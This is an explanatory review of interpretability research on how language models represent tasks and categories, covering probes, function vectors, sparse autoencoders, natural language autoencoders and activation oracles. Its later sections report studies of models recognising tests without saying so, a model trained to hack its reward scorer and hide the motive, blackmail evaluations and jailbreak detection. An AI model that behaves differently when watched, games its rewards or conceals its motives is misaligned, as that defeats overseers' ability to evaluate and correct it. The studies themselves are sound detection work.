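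The dataset is also small, with about 13 prompts per category. With 16 categories to rank, the true correlation between two models would have to be about 0.65 for the design to have an 80 percent chance of detecting agreement. Bouwens therefore reports only whether categories appear early, in the middle or late. This evidence makes it plausible that some kinds of task become readable before others, but doesn't support claims as precise as a two-layer difference.

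### One concept, several peaks

All these studies look for the layer where a category is easiest to read. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, argues that a single best layer hides much of what happens. Henry compared 250 pairs of texts for each of seven concepts, among them negation, causation, sentiment and credibility, in 35 models. The measure at each layer ℓ is the separation between the two classes:

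$$S_\ell = \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)}}$$

Here μ is the average activation of a class and σ² its total variance, so *S* is large when the averages are far apart and each class is tightly clustered. A concept allocation zone is a stretch of layers around one peak of this curve, bounded by the dips on either side.

Concepts had 2.2 zones per model on average. In Pythia-1.4B, the separation between texts that differ in the order of events peaked at layer 4, 17 percent of the way through the model, and again at layer 12, halfway through. A search for the single best layer would have found only the second peak. The direction that separated the classes also changed between peaks. For concepts with two peaks, the average cosine similarity between the early and late directions was only 0.12 to 0.41. The peaks may reflect two different distinctions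 that happen to divide the same texts.

Henry found no evidence that the early peak reflects telltale words and the late one their meaning in context. The test compared the early and late directions with the embeddings of relevant words, such as "reliable" for credibility. Both directions were almost perpendicular to those embeddings, and the early one was no closer than the late one. But the test was small, and a model could still build the early direction from words less directly.

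The number of zones depends on the method, which counts a peak if it rises above its surroundings by 0.5 percent of the highest separation and assigns every layer to a zone. *S* also ignores the direction in which activations vary, so a classifier could perform differently on two layers with equal separation. But *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports two peaks for text about mathematics and physics, at layers 15 and 32, and one for programming problems, at layer 23.

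In the first version, from May 2026, Henry reported that the order of the seven concepts was broadly consistent across models, with a median rank agreement of 0.47 and a positive value in every model. Henry withdrew the claim in the August version. Under the final definition of a concept's main zone, the median was 0.05, and 12 of 29 models had negative values. Measuring each concept's depth at its tallest peak instead raised the median to 0.43. A companion study with 17 concepts also used the tallest peak and found 0.40, with average depths ranging from 21 percent for specificity to 81 percent for exfiltration (the covert removal of data). Models may tend towards a common order, but whether the tendency appears depends on which of these two reasonable definitions a researcher uses.

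### Why layer 6 is a different place in different models

The models in Jin and colleagues' study have between 18 and 40 layers. Layer 6 is a third of the way through Gemma-2B and 15 percent of the way through Llama 2-13B. In an 80-layer model, it is less than 8 percent of the way through, only just past the stage where the model joins word fragments.

Many papers therefore give depth as a fraction, which helps but does not make models fully comparable. In Bogdan's results, relations between two items peak at 29 to 43 percent of the small model's depth. This range matches the large model's second peak well but does not match its first peak at all, so a larger model doesn't simply spread each step of a smaller one over more layers.

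The same activation in the same model can have different layer numbers in two papers, because some software numbers the embeddings as layer 0, while Henry starts counting at the output of the first layer. Papers also define the depth of a category differently. For Jin and colleagues it can be the layer where accuracy jumps or the layer where it settles, for Bogdan it is a peak, and for Henry it is a zone. A category that is readable at 90 percent accuracy by layer 5 and at 92 percent by layer 20 is early if depth is defined by the jump and late if it is defined by the peak.

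The studies broadly agree that information about meaning grows through the early layers, that some categories become readable well before others, and that many curves decline again towards the output. The main exception is the curve for genre in Mistral-7B, which keeps rising.

### How to extract a task: the function vector

A harder test than probing is to copy the model's representation of a task, such as giving antonyms, from one prompt into another and see whether the model then performs that task. Researchers have mostly done this with in-context learning, in which the prompt contains worked examples instead of an instruction and the model continues the pattern.

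Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, began with a crude version. They averaged the activations at the last token of many antonym prompts, at layer 12 of GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers. They then added this average while the model processed a single new word with no examples. GPT-J produced the word's opposite 24 percent of the time. To get a cleaner vector, they looked for the attention heads that carry the task. For antonyms the procedure goes like this:

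1. Write prompts that list pairs such as "hot: cold" and "early: late" and end with a new word. Keep the prompts that the model completes correctly.
2. Record what each attention head adds at the last token, and average it over the prompts. GPT-J has 448 heads, which gives 448 averages.
3. Shuffle the second words among the pairs so that the examples no longer show opposites. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 2. Note how much the probability of the right antonym rises, and do the same for every other head.
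4. Repeat this for many tasks, and keep the ten heads that raise the probability of the right answer most on average.
5. Add up those ten heads' averages from the antonym prompts. The sum is the function vector for antonyms.
6. Give the model a new word with no examples, and add the vector to the activation at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers.

In symbols, the function vector for a task *t* is

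$$v_t = \sum_{a \in A} \bar{a}^{\,t}$$

where *A* is the set of selected heads and ā^t^ is a head's average output on prompts for that task. The heads are the same for every task, and only their outputs differ. Most of the ten lie in GPT-J's early-middle layers, and they mainly attend to the answers in the examples ("cold" and "late" here).

Todd and colleagues tested the vectors on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French. When the prompt contained no examples, adding the vector raised accuracy from 5.5 to 57.5 percent in GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 percent in Llama 2-70B. Adding the average activation of the whole layer instead raised GPT-J's accuracy to only 9.5 percent. These percentages cover only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how well the vector triggers an ability the model already has.

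The antonym vector also worked in sentences that don't resemble a list of word pairs. GPT-J completed 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means' with the opposite of x in 0.3 percent of cases without the vector and 68 percent with it.

Adding a function vector to set the model's task worked in early and middle layers, but the effect dropped sharply in late ones. A vector for the antonym task, for example, doesn't contain the opposite of each word, so later layers have to compute the answer. A probe might still identify the task in the last layers, but too few layers would remain to carry it out.

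Function vectors can also steer a model where the logit lens, a common readout, does not detect the task. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found this by testing 4,032 transfers of function vectors between differently worded prompts, across 12 tasks and six models. Nadaf had expected the transfers to fail in such cases. The logit lens detects only information already in the form of output words, and a task need not take that form.

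### Where in the prompt the task is held

The task vector is a simpler relative of the function vector, introduced by Hendel, Geva and Globerson in 2023. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, used it to ask at which tokens a model holds the task. Their prompts consist of alternating lines that begin "Q:" and "A:", so an antonym example would be "Q: hot" followed by "A: cold". The procedure needs no search for attention heads:

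1. Write several such examples, then a dummy question and a final "A:".
2. Save the whole activation at the final colon, the last token before the answer.
3. Give the model a different question with no examples, and overwrite the activation at its final colon with the saved one.
4. Try this at a range of layers on 50 questions, and keep the layer that gives the most correct answers.

The best layers were usually in the middle of the model. Li and colleagues then repeated the transfer from the other formatting tokens ("Q", the colon after it, the line break and "A"). They also trained linear probes at each of these tokens to identify which of 14 tasks the prompt contained. They used three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 4 to 27 billion parameters.

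Once the prompt contained one complete example, the probes identified the task almost perfectly at all the formatting tokens. Differences in vocabulary helped, but the probes also accurately distinguished tasks that shared the same words. The transfer, by contrast, worked almost only from the final colon, and saved activations from most other tokens restored almost none of the model's accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that models keep a constant but inactive record of the task and form a usable version just before using it.

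The separation is not total. Copying an activation from the colon after "Q" to the final colon could partly set the task, so the inactive record contains some usable information. The main pattern also appeared in Qwen3 models, though copying from the "Q" token had somewhat more success. Part of that success probably came from tasks where the answer starts with the same token as the question.

More examples made the vector at the final colon more effective for 12 of the 14 tasks. The two exceptions involved counting how many words in a short list were colours or fruits. On these, even with 32 examples, the vector recovered less than half of the model's accuracy with the examples in the prompt. Keeping a count may require steps spread over several tokens or layers, which a single activation cannot replace.

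A task vector may also cover only the first part of a job. When prompts required a different operation on each successive word, such as an antonym and then something else, the vector usually produced the correct first answer and then lost its effect. Information about the later parts appeared at the commas before their answers. A request to "check my cover letter and then draft an email to the recruiter" might work the same way, with the model forming a usable representation of the second task only after it finishes the first. But these experiments used single words and short lists, so the result may not carry over to ordinary requests.

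### Instructions and examples

People usually ask an assistant for the opposite of a word instead of listing ten pairs of opposites. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions and examples produce the same function vector. They followed the procedure of Todd and colleagues but replaced the examples with short instructions. They replaced the shuffled examples with text unrelated to the task: a string of tokens to which the model assigns about the same probability as the instruction, a passage from Wikipedia, or an instruction for another task.

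In the best models, the instruction vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples from below 20 percent to above 50 percent across about 50 datasets. But they came mostly from different attention heads than the vectors built from examples. Of the 20 most effective heads for each kind of vector, seven were the same in Llama-3.2-3B and only four in Llama-3.1-8B. Two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is small but greater than chance.

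Adding the instruction and example vectors together usually worked better than adding either alone. This could mean that they carry different information, but in some models adding the same vector twice helped about as much, so part of the benefit comes from a stronger signal. Davidson and colleagues found better evidence of a difference when they took attention heads selected with instructions and gave them activations from examples. The resulting vector usually worked better than one made the opposite way. The heads that matter for instructions seem to play a minor part in learning from examples, while those that matter for examples seem to play a larger part in following instructions.

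Instruction tuning can move the depth of a task by several layers, even in models of the same size and design. In base models, the heads specific to instructions were several layers deeper on average than those specific to examples, but in the tuned versions the two groups were at almost the same depth. Davidson and colleagues added all vectors at one third of the depth, which worked for most models but appeared to work poorly for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

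Instruction vectors could also transfer what tuning had added. In three cases, vectors from a tuned model raised the accuracy of its base version nearly to the level that the tuned model reached with the same vectors. They had little or a slightly harmful effect on the base Llama-3.2 models. In the OLMo 2 family, whose developers publish the model after each stage of training, the vectors improved after training on sample responses and again after training on human preferences, but hardly at all after the final stage of reinforcement learning.

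Models may still have a common representation of the task, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. A function vector adds up the outputs of a few attention heads at one position, so it could miss a shared representation that takes another form. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. It finds that the last token of an instruction carries enough information to specify the task, but that activations from several layers have more effect together than their separate effects would suggest. A search for the one best layer would underestimate such a representation.

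### Task recognition in small transformers

It is hard to learn why task vectors exist by studying large models, because their representations have already formed. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on artificial problems. In one problem, each prompt showed inputs and outputs of a hidden linear function, and the model had to predict the next output. A three-layer model developed a usable task vector without training designed to produce one. Inserting this vector into a prompt with no examples gave an average squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for guessing, though the model did somewhat better when given the examples themselves.

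Adding layers often made the vector less distinct, apparently because the model spread the task over several layers. Yang and colleagues counteracted this with a training objective that rewarded the model for storing the task in one chosen place. Ordinary training has no such objective, so a large model may not hold the task in any single layer.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced a complete mechanism in an even smaller model with two layers. They trained it on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, which are random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. The chains shared the same ten states, but each had its own table of probabilities for moving between them. The "task" was to work out which chain had produced a sequence and predict its next state.

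With a small set of chains, the model learned what Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector. Attention in the second layer averages these vectors over the sequence so far to produce the task vector, φ, which works like a tally of the transitions that have occurred and differs from chain to chain. The last feed-forward block combines φ with the current state to produce the probabilities the model memorised for that chain. To test this account, Gibson and colleagues gave the model a sequence from chain A and replaced its φ with one from chain B. The model then predicted according to chain B's probabilities.

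Here the category can be decoded, the model uses it, and the researchers know how the model computes it. But this mechanism appeared only under some training conditions. When the set contained more than about 94 chains, the model first learned to look back for earlier occurrences of the current state and predict whatever had tended to follow them. This method works without identifying the chain, even on chains the model has never seen. A model can therefore adapt correctly to a task in its prompt without first categorising the task.

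## What can be found without choosing the categories in advance?

If a model sorts requests by something nobody thought to label, such as whether the writer seems to be a native speaker, probes for topic and task won't reveal it. Other methods start from the activations themselves. Sparse autoencoders break an activation into features, which researchers name afterwards. Natural language autoencoders turn an activation into a few sentences of English. With both methods, the hard part is establishing what the output means.

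### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on a language model's activations. The usual reason for training one is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that models represent more properties than an activation has numbers. The properties therefore overlap, and each number takes part in many of them. An SAE tries to separate them again in three steps:

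1. The encoder, a matrix *E*, turns the activation *x* into one score for each feature in a large dictionary.
2. A sparsity step keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to zero.
3. The decoder, a matrix *D*, holds one direction per feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's remaining score and adds up the results to give a reconstruction, x̂.

$$\tilde{z} = \mathrm{topk}(Ex), \qquad \hat{x} = D\tilde{z}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

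Training adjusts *E* and *D* to minimise the reconstruction loss 𝓛. Some SAEs have no fixed limit on the number of active features and instead add to the loss a penalty that grows with the sum of the scores. Without either constraint, a large SAE could copy the activation without separating it into features.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the loss does not reward features for making sense to people. Researchers have to name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) automated this step in *The Birth of Knowledge*. They gave a language model ten texts that strongly activated a feature and asked it to propose a label. They then gave it ten new texts, only five of which activated the feature, and asked which ones fitted the label. They kept labels with an F1 score above 0.9,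 which allows at most one false alarm and no misses.

A label can pass this test and still be wrong. If every mathematical text in the sample contains an equals sign and no other text does, the labels "mathematics" and "equals signs" predict the feature's activity equally well. Probes have the same problem, since they can detect words that usually accompany a category instead of the category itself.

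In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that a network's neurons are mostly interpretable as they are, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing ones in InceptionV1, an early image network. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in size or training data, at least 99 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. The essay is informal, and Cammarata calls the thesis a working hypothesis. If it holds for language models, researchers could look for categories directly in the neurons, without untangling them first.

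### A "mathematics" feature in GPT-2 Small

A small exploratory experiment shows how matching features to categories works and how easily it goes wrong. An independent researcher used ready-made SAEs for layers 6, 8, 10 and 11 of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters. Each SAE expands activations of 768 numbers into 24,576 features. The test set had 70 texts, ten in each of seven categories: Python code, mathematics, URLs, social media posts, formal prose, conversation and non-English text.

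For each category, the researcher picked the five features that reached the highest activation on its texts and gave each a specialist score:

$$\text{score} = n_{\text{in}} - n_{\text{out}}$$

Here *n*~in~ and *n*~out~ are the numbers of texts inside and outside the category on which the feature's activation exceeds 5. A perfect specialist scores 10, and a feature that is active on every text except those in its own category scores −60. The researcher counted a category as having a specialist if its best candidate scored above zero.

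At first almost no specialists appeared, because of two errors in the code. The first was that the average over positions included padding, the empty tokens added to shorter texts when several are processed at once. A ten-token text padded to 40 tokens lost three quarters of its signal. Once the padding was left out, specialists appeared for five categories at layer 6 and for all seven by layer 10.

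The second error was to average the model's activations before passing them through the SAE. The order matters because an SAE sets weak scores to zero. Suppose a feature's raw score is 6 on one token and −2 on each of nine others. Encoding each token first gives one 6 and nine zeros, which average 0.6. Averaging first gives −1.2, which the SAE sets to zero. With both errors fixed, all seven categories had specialists at all four layers.

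A score of 1 is enough to count towards that result, so it is less impressive than it sounds. Social media posts, mathematics and Python scored between 5 and 10, but the other four categories scored only 1 or 2. The researcher chose and scored the features on the same texts, so some of the low scores may be luck. The threshold of 5 is also easier to pass in later layers, because the highest activation rose from about 13 at layer 6 to about 37 at layer 11.

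Activations on individual tokens showed that the mathematics feature responded to the symbols +, =, ^ and /, whatever surrounded them, so it was also active on arithmetic in Python code. The Python feature responded to the characters "):" at the end of a function definition and to keywords such as "for" and "if". A word problem written without symbols would probably not activate the mathematics feature. Non-English text scored low because Chinese, Arabic and French share few surface patterns that a single feature could detect. A category that seems natural to people may correspond to many features, or to one that tracks something simpler.

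### Subjects that fade and return

GPT-2 Small is a weak model, and four layers are too few to show much about depth. Sawmya and colleagues studied all 36 layers of Pythia-12B. They ran about 26,000 exam questions through it and saved the activation at the last token of each. Their SAE was unusually small, with 512 features, only 211 of which were ever active. Because only one feature could be active at a time, the SAE sorted questions into groups more than it broke activations into parts.

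Sawmya and colleagues matched the reliable labels to nine subjects by comparing each label's wording with the subject's name. Some matches are convincing, such as "Newton's Laws Applications" for physics. Others are loose, such as "Comparative Analysis" for history and "Free Radicals and Psychoanalysis" for chemistry.

Most subjects' features were highly active in the first three layers, almost inactive through the middle of the model, and active again at the last layer. Philosophy's features faded more slowly than most, and 3 to 4 percent of them stayed active until about layer 11. Taken literally, this would mean that the model stops representing the subject in the layers where probes usually detect such information most easily.

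More likely, the subject remains but its direction changes. An SAE feature is a fixed direction, and SAEs that Sawmya and colleagues trained on layers 10 and 15 were active mostly near those layers. Researchers fit a new probe at every layer, so probes can follow a category as its direction shifts, as it did between the peaks Henry measured. The return at the last layer would then mean that activations there resemble the earliest ones again, perhaps because both stay close to particular words, as Sawmya and colleagues suggest.

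The study found that fewer than 5 percent of the features were active in models of up to 160 million parameters, against about 95 percent in a model of 410 million. Part of this jump may come from how the study compared models. The researchers rotated each model's activations to match those of Pythia-12B, which preserved the relations between individual questions poorly in the smallest models and much better from 410 million parameters onward.

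### SAE features compared with probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features could detect harmful requests better than a linear probe. They expected features to do well on unfamiliar data, because a classifier built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn quirks of its training set than one that uses every number in the activation.

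The experiment used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, just under halfway through the model, and about 4,000 training prompts. To make the task harder, the training set included harmful prompts with added jailbreaks (text designed to get round a model's refusals). It also included harmful-looking prompts that had been made innocuous, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used prompts from other datasets, along with jailbreaks and innocuous instructions that were absent from training.

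The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new data. No single SAE feature could fit even the training set. A classifier with about 20 features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on the new data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Another test suggests one cause. When the team trained probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, AUROC fell by about 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.04 to 0.05 on new data. The SAE had evidently discarded some information that matters for recognising harm in unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues also consider that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and that an SAE may represent accidental quirks as clearly as the real signal. Their experiment can't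 distinguish between these explanations.

SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless examples was active on question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful one contained only instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. The team cleaned the data, which also helped the probes that SAEs were being compared with.

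Simpler methods may share even this advantage. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that such methods could also detect these quirks and poor-quality data. Their summary, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that classifiers built on SAE features did not consistently beat the alternatives even under difficult conditions, a more negative result than they had published a few months earlier.

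Google DeepMind's team responded by giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority. By December 2025 it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to working on specific safety problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, away from breaking models down completely, towards research that can help with safety within about 18 months.

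More recently, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reported that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering, though steering is a different task from classification. A linear probe is still the better choice for a category that researchers can already name and label, but SAEs are more useful for finding something unexpected, such as the question marks.

### From an activation to a paragraph of English

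SAE features come from a fixed dictionary, and someone still has to interpret them. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method that produces readable text directly. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

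1. The *activation verbaliser* receives a fixed prompt asking for a description of an activation. The activation itself takes the place of one token's embedding in that prompt. The verbaliser then writes four or five short snippets of text, which the researchers call an explanation.
2. The *activation reconstructor* sees only the explanation. It runs the text through the model's layers up to the one that the activation came from, and a final linear step turns the result into an estimate of the original activation.

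Training rewards the pair for a close match between the original and the estimate. If *h* is the activation, *z* the explanation and AR the reconstructor, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several explanations of an activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

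The loss doesn't require readable English, and some early runs drifted into garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to list the features of a text that a language model would use to predict what comes next. A penalty then kept the verbaliser from straying far from this style. They checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

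The standard measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned this average, whatever the explanation, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. NLAs typically score 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage of training. The finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 score 0.6 to 0.8, all at a layer two thirds of the way through the model.

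Explanations also became more informative during training, but sometimes only slightly. On a classification task with known answers, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 percent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all their tasks of this kind. The 86 percent therefore shows that explanations preserve much of what the text reveals, but not that they contain anything a reader couldn't learn from the text.

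### An English message and a Russian reply

The best case for NLAs comes from a fault that nobody would have thought to probe for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The explanations already referred to Russian at tokens before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne".

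The explanations suggested that the model had taken the writer for a non-native speaker whose real language was Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted how often the explanations mentioned each language in five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The explanations persistently mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model wrote anything in it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbaliser wasn't just naming languages at random.

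The pattern may have arisen because some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to detect faint signs of the writer's "real" language and answer in it. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

This is stronger evidence than the explanations alone, because the training data is independent of the NLA. It also shows why it helps not to choose a category in advance. A probe for the writer's native language could probably have detected the same thing, but only if someone had already suspected that native language mattered.

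### When a model takes an input for a test

Developers test models in staged situations, but the results can be misleading if a model recognises the test and behaves differently. Models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for cases where Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so.

The researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and produced an explanation for each token. A second language model checked whether each explanation referred to a test or benchmark, and a transcript counted as positive if any of its 50 explanations did. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97 percent of them. The rates below come from the paper and from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers.

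| Source of the transcripts | Share with signs of test recognition |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems | 26% |
| Tests for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, Claude Code | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Real conversations on claude.ai, from users who allowed training on their data | under 1% |

In the tests for destructive actions, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The NLA rate exceeded 5 percent in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The two Claude Code transcripts the grader marked positive were conversations about designing evaluations, so the grader was probably reacting to the topic.

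The method counts a transcript as positive if even one of 50 explanations mentions a test, so rare errors can inflate the rate. If one explanation in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, about 5 percent of transcripts would count as positive. The rate on claude.ai suggests that such errors are rarer than one in a thousand in ordinary conversation, though they could be more common in text that resembles a benchmark. The method can also miss recognition. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the method detected recognition less often than the model openly stated it, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. The percentages are therefore better for comparing situations than for estimating how often the model recognises a test.

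Nobody can directly check how the model interpreted the situation, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed when it should. They rewrote prompts from eleven evaluations to look more natural, for example turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just run the analysis. The rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several differences were within the noise. They also steered the model with a direction derived from prompts that did and did not state that it was being tested. In six evaluations, steering towards a test raised the rate and steering away lowered it.

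Šekrst and Geld object that these results show only that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. That state might represent artificial wording or benchmark formatting rather than a belief about being tested. The objection is strong against the rewritten prompts, which changed those properties. It is weaker against the steering result, because that direction came from prompts that differed in whether they mentioned a test. But steering shows only that an NLA can detect such a direction when researchers add it, not that the same state arises naturally in the benchmarks.

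All of these tokens also came from the model's responses, so the rates don't show whether the model had classified the input as a test before it began to reply.

### False details and true themes

NLA explanations often contain false claims about the input. One released example from *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) is an announcement of a Korean-language event that mentions Cornell gift cards. The explanation correctly referred to an event promoting Korean at an American university, but wrongly placed it at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago.

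Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in Opus 4.6. Claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and false claims usually had some connection with the subject. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. This is fairly encouraging for research on categories, because a category is closer to a theme than to a detail. But researchers can check these claims against the text, which they can't do for claims about what the model is planning or suspects.

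Training directly against false claims helps if it is brief. Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B for 500 steps, then added 50 more in which a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, which substantially improved accuracy. When they used a judge throughout training, the NLA learned to be vague, describing the Korean event as an "academic event or presentation announcement" and hedging the rest.

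Šekrst and Geld raise a more basic problem with reconstruction, which tests whether an explanation contains enough information to *identify* an activation. An explanation can do this without correctly describing what the activation represents. For example, a verbaliser could score well just by quoting the input, since the reconstructor could run the quotation through the model's own layers.

Bazzani and Mossing's results give this worry some support. They trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that received activations from 12 positions. Like a text-only baseline for a probe, this comparison shows that recent wording alone can account for most of a high score. A higher FVE also doesn't guarantee a better explanation. Bazzani and Mossing found that reconstruction kept improving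 after the first 100 training steps while some useful content in the explanations declined, including mentions of how the model solved a mathematics problem.

Other results suggest that explanations can contain more than reworded input. Bazzani and Mossing took 849 English essays by native speakers of nine languages and removed any that revealed the writer's native language. Qwen3-8B guessed that language more accurately from NLA explanations than from the essays, with almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. The essays do contain the cues, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. Qwen3-8B seems to represent these cues without being able to report them when asked. Alternatively, the verbaliser, which has its own training, may have inferred part of the answer itself.

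Intervening on the model can provide firmer evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers and a user message that asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers took the explanation at the end of the reward instruction and changed "rewarded" to "penalised". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when steered with a random direction, although neither version of the explanation told it to give an odd number.

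This shows that the reconstructed direction affects the answer. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but argue that the state could be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers rather than a belief about rewards. The original behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt and did not appear through Anthropic's public interface.

### Asking an activation a question

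An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Does this text express a positive sentiment?" It lies between a probe and an NLA because the researcher chooses what to ask but does not need to do new training for each category. According to Anthropic, the oracle usually starts as a copy of the model under study and receives the activations alongside the question.

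The oracle is trained to answer questions about the effects of hidden system prompts, answer yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification datasets, and predict the text before or after the token that an activation came from. In the main evaluation, oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks. One task was to find a secret word that a model had been trained to hint at but never output. The oracles' training data included no activations from these specially trained models.

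The main weakness is that an oracle's answer may include information the activation doesn't contain. Anthropic's researchers give the example of a model that represents several clues about a user, but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict nationality could infer this from the clues, and the researchers would wrongly attribute the conclusion to the model. A linear probe can lead to the same mistake, but it is much less able to make inferences of its own.

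NLAs share the problem, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted mention is stronger evidence. Asking an oracle whether the model has taken the user for a Russian suggests an answer, while an NLA gets no such hint. In their tests, rewording a question also shifted oracle scores by up to ten percentage points.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) examines these faults more closely. An oracle can reconstruct the nearby text from an activation and answer from that text, a shortcut known as text inversion. It can also be biased towards one answer. On a task about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), an oracle was right only 50 percent of the time because it tended to answer "No". Yet how strongly it preferred "Yes" to "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83, so it had detected much of the difference.

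An oracle's answers are more reliable when repeated samples agree. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6 percent of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3 percent were right, but only 19.4 percent of the cases remained. Oracles trained further on narrow tasks consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can leave an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts, so a negative answer is not good evidence that a concept is absent.

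| Method | Who chooses the category | Output | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The researcher, before training | A score | Learning telltale words |
| SAE | Nobody, but someone names the features later | A list of active features | Wrong or missing features |
| Activation oracle | The researcher, in the question | An answer in words | Inferring what the model has not |
| NLA | Nobody | A short description | Invented details |

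NLAs also need much more computation than probes or SAEs, which add very little, because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to apply an NLA to every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens. They use NLAs to generate hypotheses, then check those hypotheses by other means, such as attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the output.

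### The choice of layer and position

The Claude NLAs read activations two thirds of the way through the model, so they show little about when a category first appears. If an explanation mentions Russian, that information was present by that layer, but it could have formed much earlier. Information that an earlier layer used and then discarded might not appear in the explanation at all.

An NLA at one layer can miss what an NLA at another layer finds. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide this. Explanations from an NLA just before the model's midpoint mentioned this motive, while those from NLAs two thirds of the way through the model often mentioned the individual flaws but not the motive. Automated investigators given the earlier-layer NLA but not the training data identified the motive in 12 to 15 percent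 of attempts, compared with less than 3 percent for those without an NLA.

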